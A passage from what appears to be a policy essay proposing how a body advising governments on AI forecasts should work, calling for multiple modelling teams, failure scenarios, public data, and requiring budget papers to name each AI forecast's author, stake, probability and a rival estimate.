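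To prevent this, the body should employ at least two modelling teams and publish their disagreements instead of an average. For each policy under discussion, it should include a scenario in which the government adopts the policy and it fails, and one in which the government does nothing and the outcome is good. Anthropic's paper on China included neither. The body's models and data should be public except where secrecy is unavoidable, so that outsiders can find its mistakes.

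An international body with legal access to company records would take years to create, and the leading developers expect to have transformed AI by then. Some simpler measures could start within weeks. A finance ministry could require every AI forecast in a budget paper to name its author, disclose the author's stake in the outcome, give a probability, define what it predicts, and appear beside a rival estimate. This would take an official an afternoon for each forecast, and it would have shown von der Leyen's audience whose forecast her date came from.
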